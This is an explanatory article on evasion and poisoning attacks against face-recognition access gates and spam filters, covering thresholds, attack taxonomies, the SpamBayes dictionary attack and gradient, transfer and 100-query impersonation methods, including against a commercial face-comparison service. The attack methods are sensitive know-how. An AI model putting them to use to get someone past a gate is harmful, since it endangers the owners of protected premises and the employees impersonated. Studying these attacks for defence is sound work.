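# Evasion attacks that make access-control classifiers admit the wrong person

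## How a face-recognition gate decides whom to admit

An access-control classifier is a program that decides whether to let a person in, based on a measurement of their body such as a photograph of the face. Phones, office doors, airport checkpoints and banking apps use these programs in place of a key or a password. A false acceptance admits someone who is not authorised, and a false rejection refuses someone who is. Both happen by accident, because no two photographs of a face are identical and some people look alike. In an evasion attack, someone deliberately crafts the input to make a trained classifier err, without changing the classifier. An evasion attack that aims for a false acceptance is a false-positive evasion, where "positive" means "authorised". What such an attack has to achieve depends on the steps between the camera and the lock.

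In late 2018 the United States began a pilot in which airline passengers look into a camera instead of showing a boarding pass. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 7* (Grother, Hom and colleagues, 2021) describes the process for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that tests face-recognition algorithms. Before departure, the passport authority uses the airline's passenger list to assemble a gallery of earlier photographs of the passengers. At the gate, software searches that gallery for the passenger's face. A match lets the passenger board and, for visa holders, also records their departure.

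### From the camera to a list of numbers

When a traveller steps up, the camera has to take a usable picture. At airports where the NIST team watched boarding in June 2019, some cameras failed to trigger, and others took a picture only after the traveller had moved away and come back.

Software then looks for a face in the picture and draws a box around it. It marks a few landmarks, typically the eyes, nose and mouth, and rotates and scales the crop to put them in standard positions. This alignment has a large effect on accuracy. Kilany and Mahfouz (2026), in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks*, cite a test of FaceNet, an early deep face-recognition network, in which aligning the faces first raised accuracy from 98.87% to 99.63%, eliminating about two thirds of the errors.

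The gate may next check that a living person is standing there. This liveness check, which the standards call presentation attack detection, is a separate classifier that distinguishes genuine faces from fakes, regardless of whose face it is. It guards against presentation attacks, in which someone shows the sensor a fake or altered trait, such as a photo or a mask. *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Cao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes a common order in which the liveness check comes first, followed by a quality check and then face matching. Failure at any stage ends the attempt.

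Not every gate has a liveness check. Grother and colleagues note that these checks often increase false rejections by flagging some genuine travellers, and suggest they may suit arrivals better than departures. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* of July 2025, which cover access to online government services, require the check for faces and recommend it for fingerprints and irises.

The quality check discards pictures that are too blurred, too dark or turned too far from the camera to compare. This mainly keeps authorised people from being refused needlessly. *A Lightweight Face Quality Assessment Framework to Improve Face Verification Performance* (2025) describes such a filter, which screens closed-circuit camera images before they reach the matcher.

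A neural network then turns the aligned face into a fixed-length list of numbers called an embedding. *Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (2026) describes how the data shrinks from a surveillance scene of about 2 million pixel values to an aligned face of 12,544 pixels (112 by 112), then to an embedding of 512 numbers, and finally to a single score. One such embedding takes up about 2 kilobytes, according to *City Sentinel* (2026), which describes a camera surveillance system.

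The developers train the network to map photographs of the same person to vectors that are close together and photographs of different people to vectors that are far apart. The training photographs need not include the people who will use the gate. To enrol a new employee, the operator runs one or more pictures through the trained network and stores the result as the employee's template.

From this point on, the gate compares lists of numbers. Nazari, Branco and Jourdan (2023), in *Generalized Attacks on Face Verification Systems*, put the condition for a match in one line. Image A impersonates image B if

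Dist(FM(A), FM(B)) ≤ th,

where FM is the network that maps a face to its vector, Dist is the distance between two vectors and th is the threshold. A human observer's opinion of the likeness does not enter into it. An image that yields a vector close enough to the template will match, even if a guard looking at the same image would see a different person.

### Match score and threshold

Gates use templates in two ways. In verification, the person claims an identity, for instance by presenting a card, and the system compares the new vector with the template for that identity. In identification, the system searches all the templates without a claimed identity. The aircraft gate uses identification. It takes the highest-scoring candidate in the gallery and admits the traveller if that score is high enough, even if the traveller is not that person.

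The usual match score is cosine similarity. For a new vector x and a template y,

S = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖),

where x · y is the sum of the products of corresponding entries and ‖x‖ is the length of x. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors and runs from −1 to 1. With two entries instead of 512, the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (−4, 3) stand at right angles and score 0. Some systems measure straight-line distance d instead, and then a match means a distance below the threshold. For vectors scaled to length one the two measures rank candidates identically, since d² = 2 − 2S.

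The gate decides by comparing the score with a threshold. In the convention of NIST (2019), a score at or above the threshold counts as a match. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that reach the threshold when nobody is attacking, and the false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between a person and their own template that fall below it. Raising the threshold moves the false match rate towards 0 and the false non-match rate towards 1. No threshold removes both errors, because some pairs of pictures of different people score higher than some pairs of pictures of the same person.

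A match threshold is hard to interpret on its own, because even systems that use the same family of network, ArcFace, set it at different values. *City Sentinel* reports a match above 0.35, the face-quality study above 0.5, and *Drishti AI-Event Guardian* (2026), a system for finding missing people in crowds, above 0.72. *Drishti* sets its threshold to balance precision (93% of reported matches were right) against recall (the system found 81% of the true ones) on 200 test pairs. That is too few pairs to show whether strangers match once in a thousand comparisons or once in a million, which the operator of a locked door needs to know.

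Even a carefully measured threshold is specific to the software it was measured with. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (2026) took thresholds tuned for one method of cropping and aligning the face and applied them to seven other methods, using 124,750 pairs of different people and no attack. The share of strangers who passed changed with the method. A plain crop around the face, without scaling, differed most from the rest, contrary to the paper's prediction that its result would fall between those for the uncropped photograph and the aligned face.

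Operators of secure gates usually set a tolerable false acceptance rate first and accept the resulting false rejections, because a refused employee can try again or go to a guard. NIST's guidelines require a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 or better for every demographic group but only recommend a false non-match rate under 5%.

Grother and colleagues used a simulation to measure how many travellers such a choice would wrongly reject. They filled 567 galleries with 420 travellers each, using photographs taken on entry to the United States, and searched them with 132,931 photographs taken on exit. They set the threshold so that 1 in 3,333 searches by people not on the flight would succeed. With one stored photograph per traveller, the best algorithm failed to match 0.13% of travellers. At the same level of protection against strangers, a 2018 algorithm from the company that supplied the matcher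 in use failed to match 1.29%, about ten times as many.

### How often a stranger gets in by chance

Suppose a gate searches 1,000 enrolled people, and its false match rate is 1 in 100,000. A random stranger walks up. The probability that he does not match a given template is 0.99999, and the probability that he matches none of the 1,000 is 0.99999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times. He therefore matches somebody with probability

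1 − (1 − 0.00001)^1000 ≈ 0.00995,

or about 1%. If ten different strangers try, the gate makes 10,000 comparisons, and the probability that at least one of them gets in is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^10,000, about 9.5%. With a hundred strangers it is 63%.

NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* gives the probability that a search by an outsider returns a match as 1 − (1 − FMR)^N, where N is the number of people enrolled and FMR is the false match rate. NIST calls this probability the false positive identification rate. It is close to N × FMR as long as that product is small. Because this probability grows with N, a false match rate that is good enough for verification may be too high for identification. At a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, the figure in NIST's guidelines, a stranger who presents someone else's card has one chance in 10,000 of passing the face comparison. If the gate instead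 searches 1,000 templates at the same threshold, the stranger has a 9.5% chance of getting in.

The more travellers a gate has enrolled, the stricter each comparison must be. By the formula, a gate with 420 travellers keeps its false-positive rate at 1 in 3,333 only if no more than about one comparison in 1.4 million produces a false match. With 42,000 travellers, the gallery size Grother and colleagues used to model a central airport checkpoint, the limit is one in 140 million. Meeting it requires a higher threshold, which also causes the gate to reject more authorised travellers. The algorithm that missed 0.13% of travellers in the small galleries missed 0.61% in the large ones.

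The calculation assumes that each comparison is independent and has the same small chance of a match, and that one stranger's result has no bearing on the next stranger's. In practice, false match rates differ between demographic groups, and they depend on how the person at the gate and the people in the gallery pair up by age, sex and country of birth. If most of an office's staff resemble the stranger in these respects, the average rate may badly understate his chance of a false match; at ten times the average rate, a 1% chance becomes 9.5%. One stranger who returns ten times also differs from ten strangers, because his face and its near matches stay the same. Some software does not fit the model either. Most identification algorithms compare the new face with each template in turn, but NIST found that a significant minority do not, and some of those adjust their scores so that the size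 of the gallery has no effect on false acceptances. For these algorithms, only a test with real searches gives the rate.

Chance matches occur at working gates. During the airport visits of June 2019, a boarding camera captured airline staff standing nearby and matched them to passengers. Such a match would be enough for a stowaway, who can take any passenger's place. Someone who needs to pass as one particular person is much less likely to succeed by luck. In the example above, his chance is 1 in 100,000, compared with 1 in 100 for the stowaway.

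All of these rates describe people who are not trying to deceive the gate. Security engineers call such a person a zero-effort impostor. In its guidelines, NIST sets the limit of 1 in 10,000 for that case and warns that the false match rate "does not account for active impersonation attacks". An attacker can choose whom to imitate, prepare what the camera will see, and keep whatever raises the score. A false match rate of one in a million therefore does not limit how often a prepared attacker succeeds.

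Fingerprint and voice systems work the same way and have the same two error rates. A sensor takes a sample, software extracts features and compares them with a template, and a threshold determines whether they match. Biometric Update's *Idemia PS hails progress of fingerprint biometrics at scale* reports that in a NIST test of fingerprint searches, one company's algorithm missed 0.03% of the people it should have found in a search of 1.6 million images, at a false positive rate of 0.1% or lower. Voice has fallen out of favour as proof of identity, and NIST's guidelines forbid its use for logging in.

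### Where an attacker can reach the system

A list of weak points drawn up for fingerprint readers by the researchers Bolle, Connell and Ratha still serves for biometric systems in general. *Enhanced Secure Algorithm for Fingerprint Recognition* (2014) reproduces its eight entries. Four are components (the sensor, the feature extractor, the matcher and the template database), and four are the channels that carry data between them and on to the door. For a face-recognition gate that learns from examples, the places to watch are these:

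- The face. An attacker can alter his own appearance, with cosmetics or a mask for instance.
- The space before the camera. He can hold up a photograph or a screen, or change something else in the scene.
- The data path. In an injection attack he feeds false data into the system behind the sensor, so that the camera no longer matters. If he can replace the final answer on its way to the lock, the classifier no longer matters either.
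- The stored templates. *Security in biometric systems* (2020) lists three things an intruder might do in the database: change an enrolled person's template to fit himself, register somebody who has no right to enter, or lock out a legitimate user.
- The training data. Anyone who can add or change training examples can influence what the network learns. This is poisoning, and the eight-point list has no entry for it.

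Evasion attacks leave the trained network and the templates unchanged, so they work through the face, the scene or the data path. An attacker can use access to any one of these for different goals. *A Survey on Modality Characteristics, Performance Evaluation Metrics, and Security* (2019) points out, for example, that false vectors sent to the matcher can get one person past it or cause so many false rejections that the system becomes useless.

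The attacker's knowledge matters as much as his reach. NIST's (2025) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning defines a white-box attack as one in which he has full knowledge of the system, including the network's design and its training data. He can then calculate how any small change to the image would move the match score, and search for a helpful change on his own computer. In a black-box attack he has little or no such knowledge and can at most submit inputs and observe the answers. If the answers include the score, he can tell whether a change brings him closer to a match. He learns much less if he can see only whether the door opens.

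A black-box attacker who works by trial and error needs many queries, usually between 10,000 and 1,000,000 for conventional attacks on digital images, according to Cao and colleagues. Under NIST's guidelines, a system stops a user after at most 50 consecutive failures, or 100 where an adequate liveness check is in place, and imposes delays well before that. Enforcing such limits blocks this kind of search at the sensor. The attacker can get around them with a transfer attack, in which he prepares the input on a different network that he controls and relies on the target to make the same mistake.

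Commercial developers usually keep their networks' parameters secret, so Kilany and Mahfouz consider white-box access unlikely in practice. Researchers still assume it to test a system against the worst case. Many real situations fall between white-box and black-box access, and NIST calls these gray-box. *City Sentinel* and *Drishti* both name the family of network their systems use and the length of its vectors, so a reader of either paper knows more about the system than a black-box attacker would.

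## False acceptance and flooding with errors: two different attacks

An attacker who can influence what a gate receives may want it to let him in, which takes one false acceptance. Or he may want to stop it from working, which he can do by flooding it, meaning that he causes so many wrong predictions that people can no longer use it. In computer security, an engineered false acceptance is called a violation of the gate's integrity, and flooding a violation of its availability. The two attacks are easy to confuse because authors count errors under opposite sign conventions and use "evasion" for two different things.

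### Influence, violation and specificity

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, proposed a way of sorting attacks on learning systems that researchers still used more than a decade later. Their running example was an intrusion detection system, a program that labels each event on a computer network as normal or as an intrusion. They sorted attacks along three axes:

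- Influence. A causative attack changes what the system learns, by way of its training data. An exploratory attack leaves the training alone and works on the finished classifier, for instance by sending it inputs and watching the answers.
- Security violation. An integrity attack gets an intrusion labelled as normal. An availability attack produces so many errors that the system becomes effectively unusable.
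- Specificity. A targeted attack concerns one input or a small set of them. An indiscriminate attacker is content with any success in a wide class. The authors treat this axis as a continuous scale.

*Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli's 2018 history of the field, builds on the same scheme but uses the more common names for the two kinds of influence, poisoning for causative attacks and evasion for exploratory ones. Under the scheme, a false-positive evasion at a gate is an exploratory integrity attack.

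In access control, "targeted" can refer to which inputs the classifier gets wrong or to which wrong answer the attacker wants. The first is the specificity axis, and the second is a separate property that Biggio and Roli call error specificity. Someone who has to pass as the finance director needs the classifier to identify them as that one person, while a stowaway at an aircraft gate can use a match with any passenger. Some authors use "targeted" for error specificity too, but Biggio and Roli avoid this because they find it confusing.

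Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, illustrated the scheme with four attacks on a spam filter. In the first, a spammer disguises the telltale words in his message so that the trained filter misses it. In the second, he starts by sending harmless messages containing the words of his planned advertisement, so that the filter learns to treat them as harmless. In the third, he trains the filter to block legitimate mail. In the fourth, he sends out spam with the victim's address as the sender, and the victim's inbox fills with delivery failures, holiday notices and angry replies. The filter is right to deliver these replies because none of them is spam, but the victim can no longer find his real mail. An availability attack can therefore succeed without any classification error. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *SoK*, a survey of machine-learning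 security, accordingly consider availability ill defined for a model in isolation and apply the term to the whole system around it.

The 2010 paper also describes an attack as a game. The defender chooses a learning procedure, which produces a classifier f. The attacker, who may know a great deal about f or very little, influences the set E of inputs that f will face. The defender then pays

total cost = Σ C(x, f(x), y), summed over all (x, y) in E,

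where x is an input, y its true label, f(x) the label the classifier gives it and C the cost of that combination. In an integrity attack, the high costs fall on the intruders whom the classifier lets through. In an availability attack, they fall on the legitimate inputs it blocks. A targeted attack concentrates the cost on a few inputs and an indiscriminate one spreads it over many. The formula makes clear why a plain error rate is a poor measure of an attack. An error rate gives every mistake the same weight, whereas C can make one mistake cost more than a thousand others.

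### How the definitions have changed

In 2006 an integrity attack meant one that caused false negatives only, that is, intrusions labelled as normal. Availability attacks were a "broader class" that could involve both false negatives and false positives. By 2010 Barreno and colleagues had tied each violation more closely to one kind of error. Integrity attacks worked through false negatives, and availability attacks denied service "usually via false positives". *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) contains both definitions of availability attacks. Its list of definitions includes both kinds of error, but the explanation beneath it mentions only false positives. The paper also adds privacy as a third violation, in which the attacker uses the system's answers to learn confidential information.

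*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current NIST taxonomy, has the same title as the 2011 paper, but its definitions don't mention false positives or false negatives. An integrity violation forces a system to "produce predictions that align with the adversary's objective". An availability breakdown disrupts other people's "timely and reliable access to its services". Both definitions apply to spam filters and to systems that control doors. The availability definition also covers attacks that waste a model's time or energy without changing its answers, which NIST calls energy-latency attacks. Barreno and colleagues described a similar possibility in 2010. Some spam filters search attached images for advertisements, which takes much longer than reading text, so a sender of many images could delay everyone's mail.

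NIST's index of attacks lists evasion only under integrity. Under availability, it lists three kinds of poisoning and the energy-latency attack. Altering what a gate's camera sees so that the gate refuses everybody would meet the definition of an availability breakdown, but the index has no entry for this method. The older scheme classifies it as an exploratory availability attack. Barreno and colleagues found such attacks on learning components uncommon. They suspected that an attacker who wants to deny service but has no control over the training has more effective ways to do it.

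NIST's definitions overlap. If an attacker wants to close the entrance, hundreds of false rejections are also predictions that align with his objective, so a flood meets both definitions. Biggio and Roli distinguish the two more clearly. An integrity violation evades detection "without compromising normal system operation", while an availability violation damages functions that legitimate users rely on. For a gate, the difference is whether authorised people can still get through during the attack.

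### What "positive" means

Most of the early work concerned spam and network intrusions. In a spam filter, a positive result means "malicious", so spam that gets through is a false negative and a legitimate message that the filter blocks is a false positive. In a face-recognition gate, a positive result means "this person may enter", so an intruder who gets through is a false positive.

| | Spam or intrusion filter | Access gate |
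|---|---|---|
| "Positive" means | malicious | authorised |
| The wrong input gets through | false negative | false positive (false acceptance) |
| A legitimate input is refused | false positive | false negative (false rejection) |
| Error an integrity attack seeks | false negative | false positive |
| Error that flooding usually produces | false positives | false negatives |

Treating false positives as a sign of an availability attack, as one would for a spam filter, is therefore wrong for access control. eCampusOntario's *Categories of Attacks*, a page from a 2025 textbook, defines an availability attack as one that increases false positives. Under this definition, a successful impersonation at a face-recognition gate would count as an availability attack, although the gate still works normally for everyone else. Papernot and colleagues' survey correctly classifies causing false positives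 in a face-recognition system as an attack on the integrity of authentication.

A single gate can use both conventions. Its matcher counts a match as positive, but the developers of its liveness check may count a fake as positive. Someone who holds up a photograph of an employee then needs a false positive from the matcher and a false negative from the liveness check in the same attempt. The terms "false acceptance" and "false rejection" avoid this confusion because they describe whether the gate wrongly admits or refuses someone.

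The phrase "false positive" has another use in work on image classifiers. Papernot and colleagues note that these classifiers always assign some class, even to random noise, and that an attacker can find noise that a classifier will confidently label. They consider the security consequences minor because a human would not put such an image in any of the classes. This reasoning assumes that a human sees the image, but an unattended gate opens for any input that passes its checks.

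### Two meanings of "evasion"

The term "evasion", meaning fooling a trained classifier, suits access control less well than spam filtering. A spammer wants his message to evade detection, but an intruder wants the system to recognise him as somebody else.

People who test biometric systems often use "evasion" to mean concealment, in which a person avoids being matched to their own record. Papers on face recognition call this dodging. For example, a wanted man might try it on a camera that compares passers-by with a police watchlist. A "positive" there means "on the list", so he is trying to cause a false negative.

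Concealment is of little use to an intruder at an ordinary office door, which opens only for people the system recognises. It helps a person get in only where the system admits everyone except those on a list, as a casino might with customers it has banned. A high success rate for "evasion attacks on face recognition" may refer to people who passed as someone else or to people who avoided being recognised at all. Only the rate for impersonation helps show whether a stranger could get through a locked door.

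### One error against four hundred

Suppose an office gate makes 2,000 decisions a day. An attacker who causes one false acceptance raises the day's error rate by 0.05 percentage points. Another attacker who causes 400 false rejections raises it by 20 percentage points and blocks the entrance. If a guard needs two minutes to check each refused employee by hand, the 400 checks take more than 13 hours.

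Suppose that the gate, without any attack, wrongly refuses 2% of the people it sees, or about 40 a day. If these errors are independent, their number typically varies from day to day by about

√(2,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) ≈ 6.3.

The operator cannot distinguish one additional error from this variation, but will notice 400 within minutes because that is more than sixty times the variation.

The difference in visibility is larger than these numbers suggest. The operator hears about false rejections because refused employees complain, but an intruder whom the gate mistakes for an employee does not, and the log records an ordinary entry by that employee. Only someone who knows the true identity of everyone who stood at the gate that day could measure the 0.05 points. The operator might still discover the intrusion if the employee was on holiday, for example, or if the log shows her entering twice without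 leaving, but he can't discover it from the error rate on his screen.

The two attacks also harm different people. A false acceptance harms whoever owns what the door protects, and perhaps the employee whose name appears in the log. A flood of errors harms everyone who has a right to enter, and the operator, who has to find another way to let them in. An intruder may need only a minute inside, and fixing the classifier afterwards will not undo what they took or saw. The damage from a flood continues while the gate is failing and mostly stops when it works again.

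An operator can respond to false acceptances by raising the match threshold, adding or improving a liveness check, or requiring a card as well as a face. During a flood of false rejections, the operator needs a working substitute for the gate and a way to restore it, such as removing whatever interferes with the camera or going back to an earlier copy of the software. Some remedies for one attack worsen the other. If an operator mistakes a flood for an attempted break-in and raises the threshold, the gate rejects more people and the queue gets longer.

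Flooding also requires more of an evasion attacker than getting in does. Disguising his own face can spoil only his own attempts. To cause 400 false rejections, he has to affect what the gate receives from 400 other people, which means interfering with the scene or the data path. Someone with that much access who only wants to close the entrance could cover the lens or cut the power. Such attackers have better options than the classifier, as Barreno and colleagues suspect. Flooding makes more sense for an attacker who can influence what the system learns, because one change to the model can affect every later decision.

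### The dictionary attack on SpamBayes

The best-documented example of flooding through a learning system is a 2008 experiment by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues on SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter with more than 700,000 downloads. SpamBayes learns from messages already marked as spam or legitimate, and gives each word a score that estimates how likely a message containing it is to be spam. To classify a new message, it combines the scores of the most informative words and compares the result with two thresholds, which separate "legitimate", "unsure" and "spam".

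The researchers assumed that an organisation retrains the filter regularly on the mail it receives, for instance every week. Their attacker sends messages that contain an entire dictionary. Even though the organisation correctly labels these messages as spam, training on them teaches the filter that ordinary words are signs of spam.

Suppose half the messages in a training inbox are spam, and a certain word appears in two legitimate messages and no spam. Ten attack messages containing the word raise the share of spam among messages with that word from 0% to 83%, or ten of twelve. For a common word that appeared in 100 legitimate messages and two spam messages, the same attack raises the share only from about 2% to 11%. SpamBayes smooths these figures before using them, but the pattern remains, and Huang and colleagues note that rare words are the most vulnerable because their scores are based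 on so little evidence. However, rare words are also less likely to appear in the next message, which limits what the attacker gains from them.

Nelson and colleagues also worked out why a dictionary is a good choice. Adding one word to the attack message does not change the score of any other word, and raising a word's score never lowers the score of a message that contains it. An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail therefore does best by including every possible word. No one can send such a message in practice, but a dictionary approximates it.

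The team tested the attack on a public collection of 92,189 emails, mostly from the records of the energy company Enron. They trained the filter on 10,000 messages and added 101 attack messages, or 1% of the total. They judged that most users would then gain nothing from keeping the filter. In 2010 Barreno and colleagues published detailed figures for smaller inboxes of about 1,000 messages, again with 1% (roughly ten) attack messages.

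| Words in the attack messages | Legitimate mail labelled legitimate | Legitimate mail labelled unsure | Legitimate mail labelled spam | Spam labelled spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 97% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 80% |
| English dictionary | 66% | 23% | 12% | 98% |
| Common words from Usenet, an online discussion network | 47% | 29% | 24% | 99% |
| Every possible word (simulated) | 4.6% | 12% | 83% | 100% |

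The last column shows how different flooding is from a break-in. The filter caught more spam under attack than before, because it had become more likely to label any message as spam. A gate in the same condition would refuse nearly all employees and intruders. Someone who looked only at false acceptances would conclude that the gate had become more secure.

The figure of 1% understates the attacker's effort, because an email containing a dictionary is very long. When attack messages with the Usenet words made up 2% of the training set, they contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail together, so an administrator who looked at message sizes would have noticed them.

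A defence that Nelson and colleagues called Reject On Negative Impact trains the filter with and without each new message, compares the results on other mail and discards the message if it makes them much worse. In the first, small test, it caught every dictionary message without discarding any ordinary spam. In a larger test in 2010, it again caught every dictionary message but also discarded about 3% of ordinary messages. When there was no attack, it lowered the share of legitimate mail that the filter recognised from 97% to 95%, and it made training roughly a hundred times slower.

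The attack depends on SpamBayes retraining on messages from strangers, so it would not work against a gate whose network and templates stay fixed after installation. The experiment shows how little an attacker may need to contribute to a system that learns from whatever it receives.

### Shutting out one person

Availability attacks can involve few errors. The same researchers built a "focused" attack, meant to make the victim miss one particular email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker sends spam containing words he expects in the bid. In the 2010 tests, again with 1% contamination, an attacker who guessed half the words got the target message labelled spam in 23% of cases and unsure in 71%. When he guessed them all, the filter labelled it spam in 86% of cases.

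The defence that stopped the dictionary attack was much less effective against the focused attack. Even when the attacker guessed every word of the target correctly, the defence removed only a quarter of the attack messages, and the filter still labelled 66% of the targets as spam. The defence measures how much a message harms the filtering of other mail, and a focused attack does little harm to anything except its target.

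The equivalent at a gate would be a false rejection of one chosen employee on one chosen morning. It would raise the day's error rate by 0.05 points, the same as a single false acceptance. Unlike with a false acceptance, someone would notice the error, but the employee would probably take it for one of the gate's ordinary mistakes.

Attackers can also use security rules to lock out legitimate users. Barreno and colleagues imagined a network defence that blocks any computer that intrusions appear to come from. An attacker could fake intrusions from a legitimate computer so that the defence blocks it. A gate that suspends an identity after too many failed attempts has a similar weakness. A stranger who repeatedly claims to be a certain employee may get that employee suspended, even if the matcher correctly refuses every attempt. NIST's limits on consecutive failures make guessing harder, but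 they also make this attack possible, so an operator needs a reliable way to reinstate the real employee.

### When a flood helps someone get in

Flooding can also be a first step towards entry. The 2006 paper raised the question of whether an attacker could degrade an intrusion detection system until its administrators had to switch it off. Huang and colleagues describe the same plan against spam filters. If the filter hides enough legitimate mail, the user will probably disable it and then see the spammer's advertisements, even though the filter never misclassified them as legitimate.

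The operator of a flooded gate might respond by lowering the match threshold, so that employees whose scores have dropped can pass again. If the lower threshold made false matches ten times as frequent at the gate with 1,000 enrolled people described earlier, a random stranger's chance of getting in would rise from about 1% to 9.5%. A prepared attacker would also benefit, since his imitation would no longer have to be as good.

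Some systems might lower the threshold automatically. Nelson and colleagues proposed thresholds that adjust themselves to the data as a second defence for SpamBayes. This makes sense against a dictionary attack, which raises the scores of spam and legitimate mail together. Spam still tends to score higher, so a new threshold can separate the two. A gate that lowered its threshold whenever employees' scores fell would rely on strangers' scores falling too. But an attacker who causes the disturbance may be able to stop it just before his own attempt and present an undisturbed picture while the threshold is still low.

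The other likely response is to open a staffed side door. Security then depends on what the guard checks instead of on the classifier. The intruder may have gained little if the guard compares each face with a photograph on file, but can get in without fooling the classifier if the guard admits anyone who looks annoyed and carries a laptop.

It is unknown how often operators would react in these ways. The SpamBayes experiments counted mislabelled messages and did not observe whether any real user switched the filter off. Switching off a spam filter lets in every waiting advertisement, but an intruder at a building has to be at the entrance while the weaker arrangement lasts, with guards and a queue of employees watching. The danger is greatest where the fallback is weak and nobody is present, such as at a remote site that staff unlock by telephone when the camera fails.

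A flood of errors that ends with an intruder inside violates both the integrity and availability goals, even if the classifier never made a false acceptance. Barreno and colleagues define the integrity goal as preventing attackers from reaching the system's assets, and the availability goal as preventing them from interfering with normal operation. The gate's error count would show only the flood. To find the entry, an investigator would have to check who came through the side door, and who changed the threshold and when.

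## Experiments on digital files

In many experiments on false-positive evasion, researchers prepare a picture or recording as a file, feed it directly to a recognition program and read the match score. Because they don't use a physical door or camera, they can run thousands of trials and know exactly what the program received. Some researchers try to match one enrolled person, while others look for a single input that matches as many enrolled people as possible.

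### Impersonating one person

Suppose an attacker has a photograph x of himself and wants a program to match it with an employee whose template is t. He looks for an altered photograph x′ that solves this problem:

maximise S(FM(x′), t), subject to |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i,

where FM and S are the network and the match score, as before, and ε is the largest change he allows in any pixel. He can stop as soon as the score reaches the threshold. The bound keeps the picture looking like him, so that a person who compares it with his face notices nothing. With ε = 0 he is an ordinary stranger hoping for a chance match, and the larger ε is, the more room he has to raise the score.

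In the white-box case, the attacker can calculate which changes to the photograph will raise the score. He uses the score's gradient, a list of numbers that gives, for each pixel, the rate at which the score rises as that pixel gets brighter. Developers also use gradients, to adjust a network's parameters during training. The attacker often uses the same software to adjust the photograph while leaving the parameters unchanged.

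An example shows how much the gradient helps. Suppose an aligned face has 12,544 pixels, and changing any one of them by a single grey level moves the score up or down by 0.00005. If the attacker uses the gradient to change every pixel by one level in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by 12,544 × 0.00005, or about 0.63, which is enough to lift it from 0 past a threshold of 0.5. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and typically move the score by only √12,544 × 0.00005, or about 0.006. A real network responds less regularly, so the attacker takes small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one.

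Nazari and colleagues altered a photograph of Albert Einstein to match ten randomly chosen people, one at a time, and succeeded all ten times. They had full access to the network, FaceNet from 2015, and used a threshold at which one in 1,000 comparisons between strangers produces a match. Ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%, but the white-box attack is almost certainly easy on a network of that age.

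### Changes that work on another network

An attacker who does not have the gate's network can try a transfer attack. This can work because developers train face-recognition networks for the same task on similar photographs, so the networks come to depend on similar facial features. A change that moves a picture towards the target in one network therefore often moves it the same way in another.

How often these attacks succeed depends on whose face is in the photograph. In *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation*, Kim, Paik and colleagues (2025) altered photographs until one network no longer matched them with the originals, then gave the same files to a second network. The photographs came from two collections, Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) and FairFace. LFW contains 13,233 photographs of 5,749 people, more than three quarters of them white, while more than three quarters of the faces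 in FairFace are not white.

| Size of the change | Photographs | Success on the first network | Success on the second network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | LFW | 26.4% | 6.3% |
| Smaller | FairFace | 89.9% | 1.0% |
| Larger | LFW | 99.8% | 87.6% |
| Larger | FairFace | 99.8% | 5.3% |

With the larger change, most of the LFW pictures fooled both networks, but hardly any of the FairFace pictures did. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which consisted mostly of white faces. Two networks trained on few faces of a certain kind represent those faces differently, so a change made to fool one has little effect on the other. The test measured concealment rather than impersonation, because success at impersonation also depends on which photograph the attacker starts from. It shows how much less effective an attack can be on a network it wasn't made for, but it doesn't measure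 how often an attacker would get through a door.

### Match scores as a guide

If a program returns its match score, an attacker can use the score to estimate the gradient. The simplest method is to change one pixel, note whether the score rises, and go on to the next. Estimating a single gradient this way takes 12,544 queries for a face image of 12,544 pixels, and the attacker needs many gradients. Better methods need fewer queries, but usually still at least 10,000. An operator may also notice a long series of nearly identical pictures, each based on the score returned for the last.

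Kim and colleagues reduced the number of comparisons to 100 per target. The attacker can send them all at once because none depends on another's result. The team compared a photograph of the target with 100 artificial reference faces and used the scores as coordinates, much as distances to known landmarks fix a position on a map. They then used these coordinates and a network of their own to generate a new face that the tested program would place near the target. The new face need not look like the target, and the team deliberately produced faces that differed from the target in sex or ethnic group.

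A hundred scores are enough to make a rough copy of the target's vector that passes as a match, even though they cannot determine all 512 of its numbers. When a random direction in d-dimensional space is projected onto a k-dimensional subspace, the squared cosine between the direction and its projection averages k/d. For k = 100 and d = 512, that corresponds to a match score of about √(100/512) ≈ 0.44, which is above the typical threshold of about 0.34 given in the paper.

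The researchers tried this on a face-comparison service that Amazon sells to other companies. The service takes two photographs and returns a confidence score between 0 and 1. The default threshold is 0.8, and Amazon recommends 0.99 for police use. An attempt counted as a success only if the service matched the generated face with the target and also classified it as the opposite sex. The table shows the results for the better of two face generators, alongside those for a transfer attack that sent no queries.

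| Target photographs | Generated faces | No queries, 0.8 | No queries, 0.99 | 100 queries, 0.8 | 100 queries, 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFW | Male | 47.96% | 7.06% | 91.45% | 5.95% |
| LFW | Female | 23.80% | 2.33% | 86.46% | 4.51% |
| FairFace | Male | 0.01% | 0% | 93.87% | 13.70% |
| FairFace | Female | 0% | 0% | 91.00% | 12.33% |

The scores made the greatest difference for the FairFace targets, where transfer alone had failed almost completely. The stricter threshold stopped most of the attacks in this table. It was less reliable for 500 people from a third collection, where 8.6% to 41.0% of the generated faces passed at 0.99, depending on the sex or ethnic group the researchers chose.

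The figure of 100 queries doesn't include the 10,000 scores the attacker needs from the service for comparing 100 reference faces with one another. He can reuse these scores for every later target. Without them, success fell to between 58% and 72% at the default threshold and stayed below 1.5% at a threshold of 0.99.

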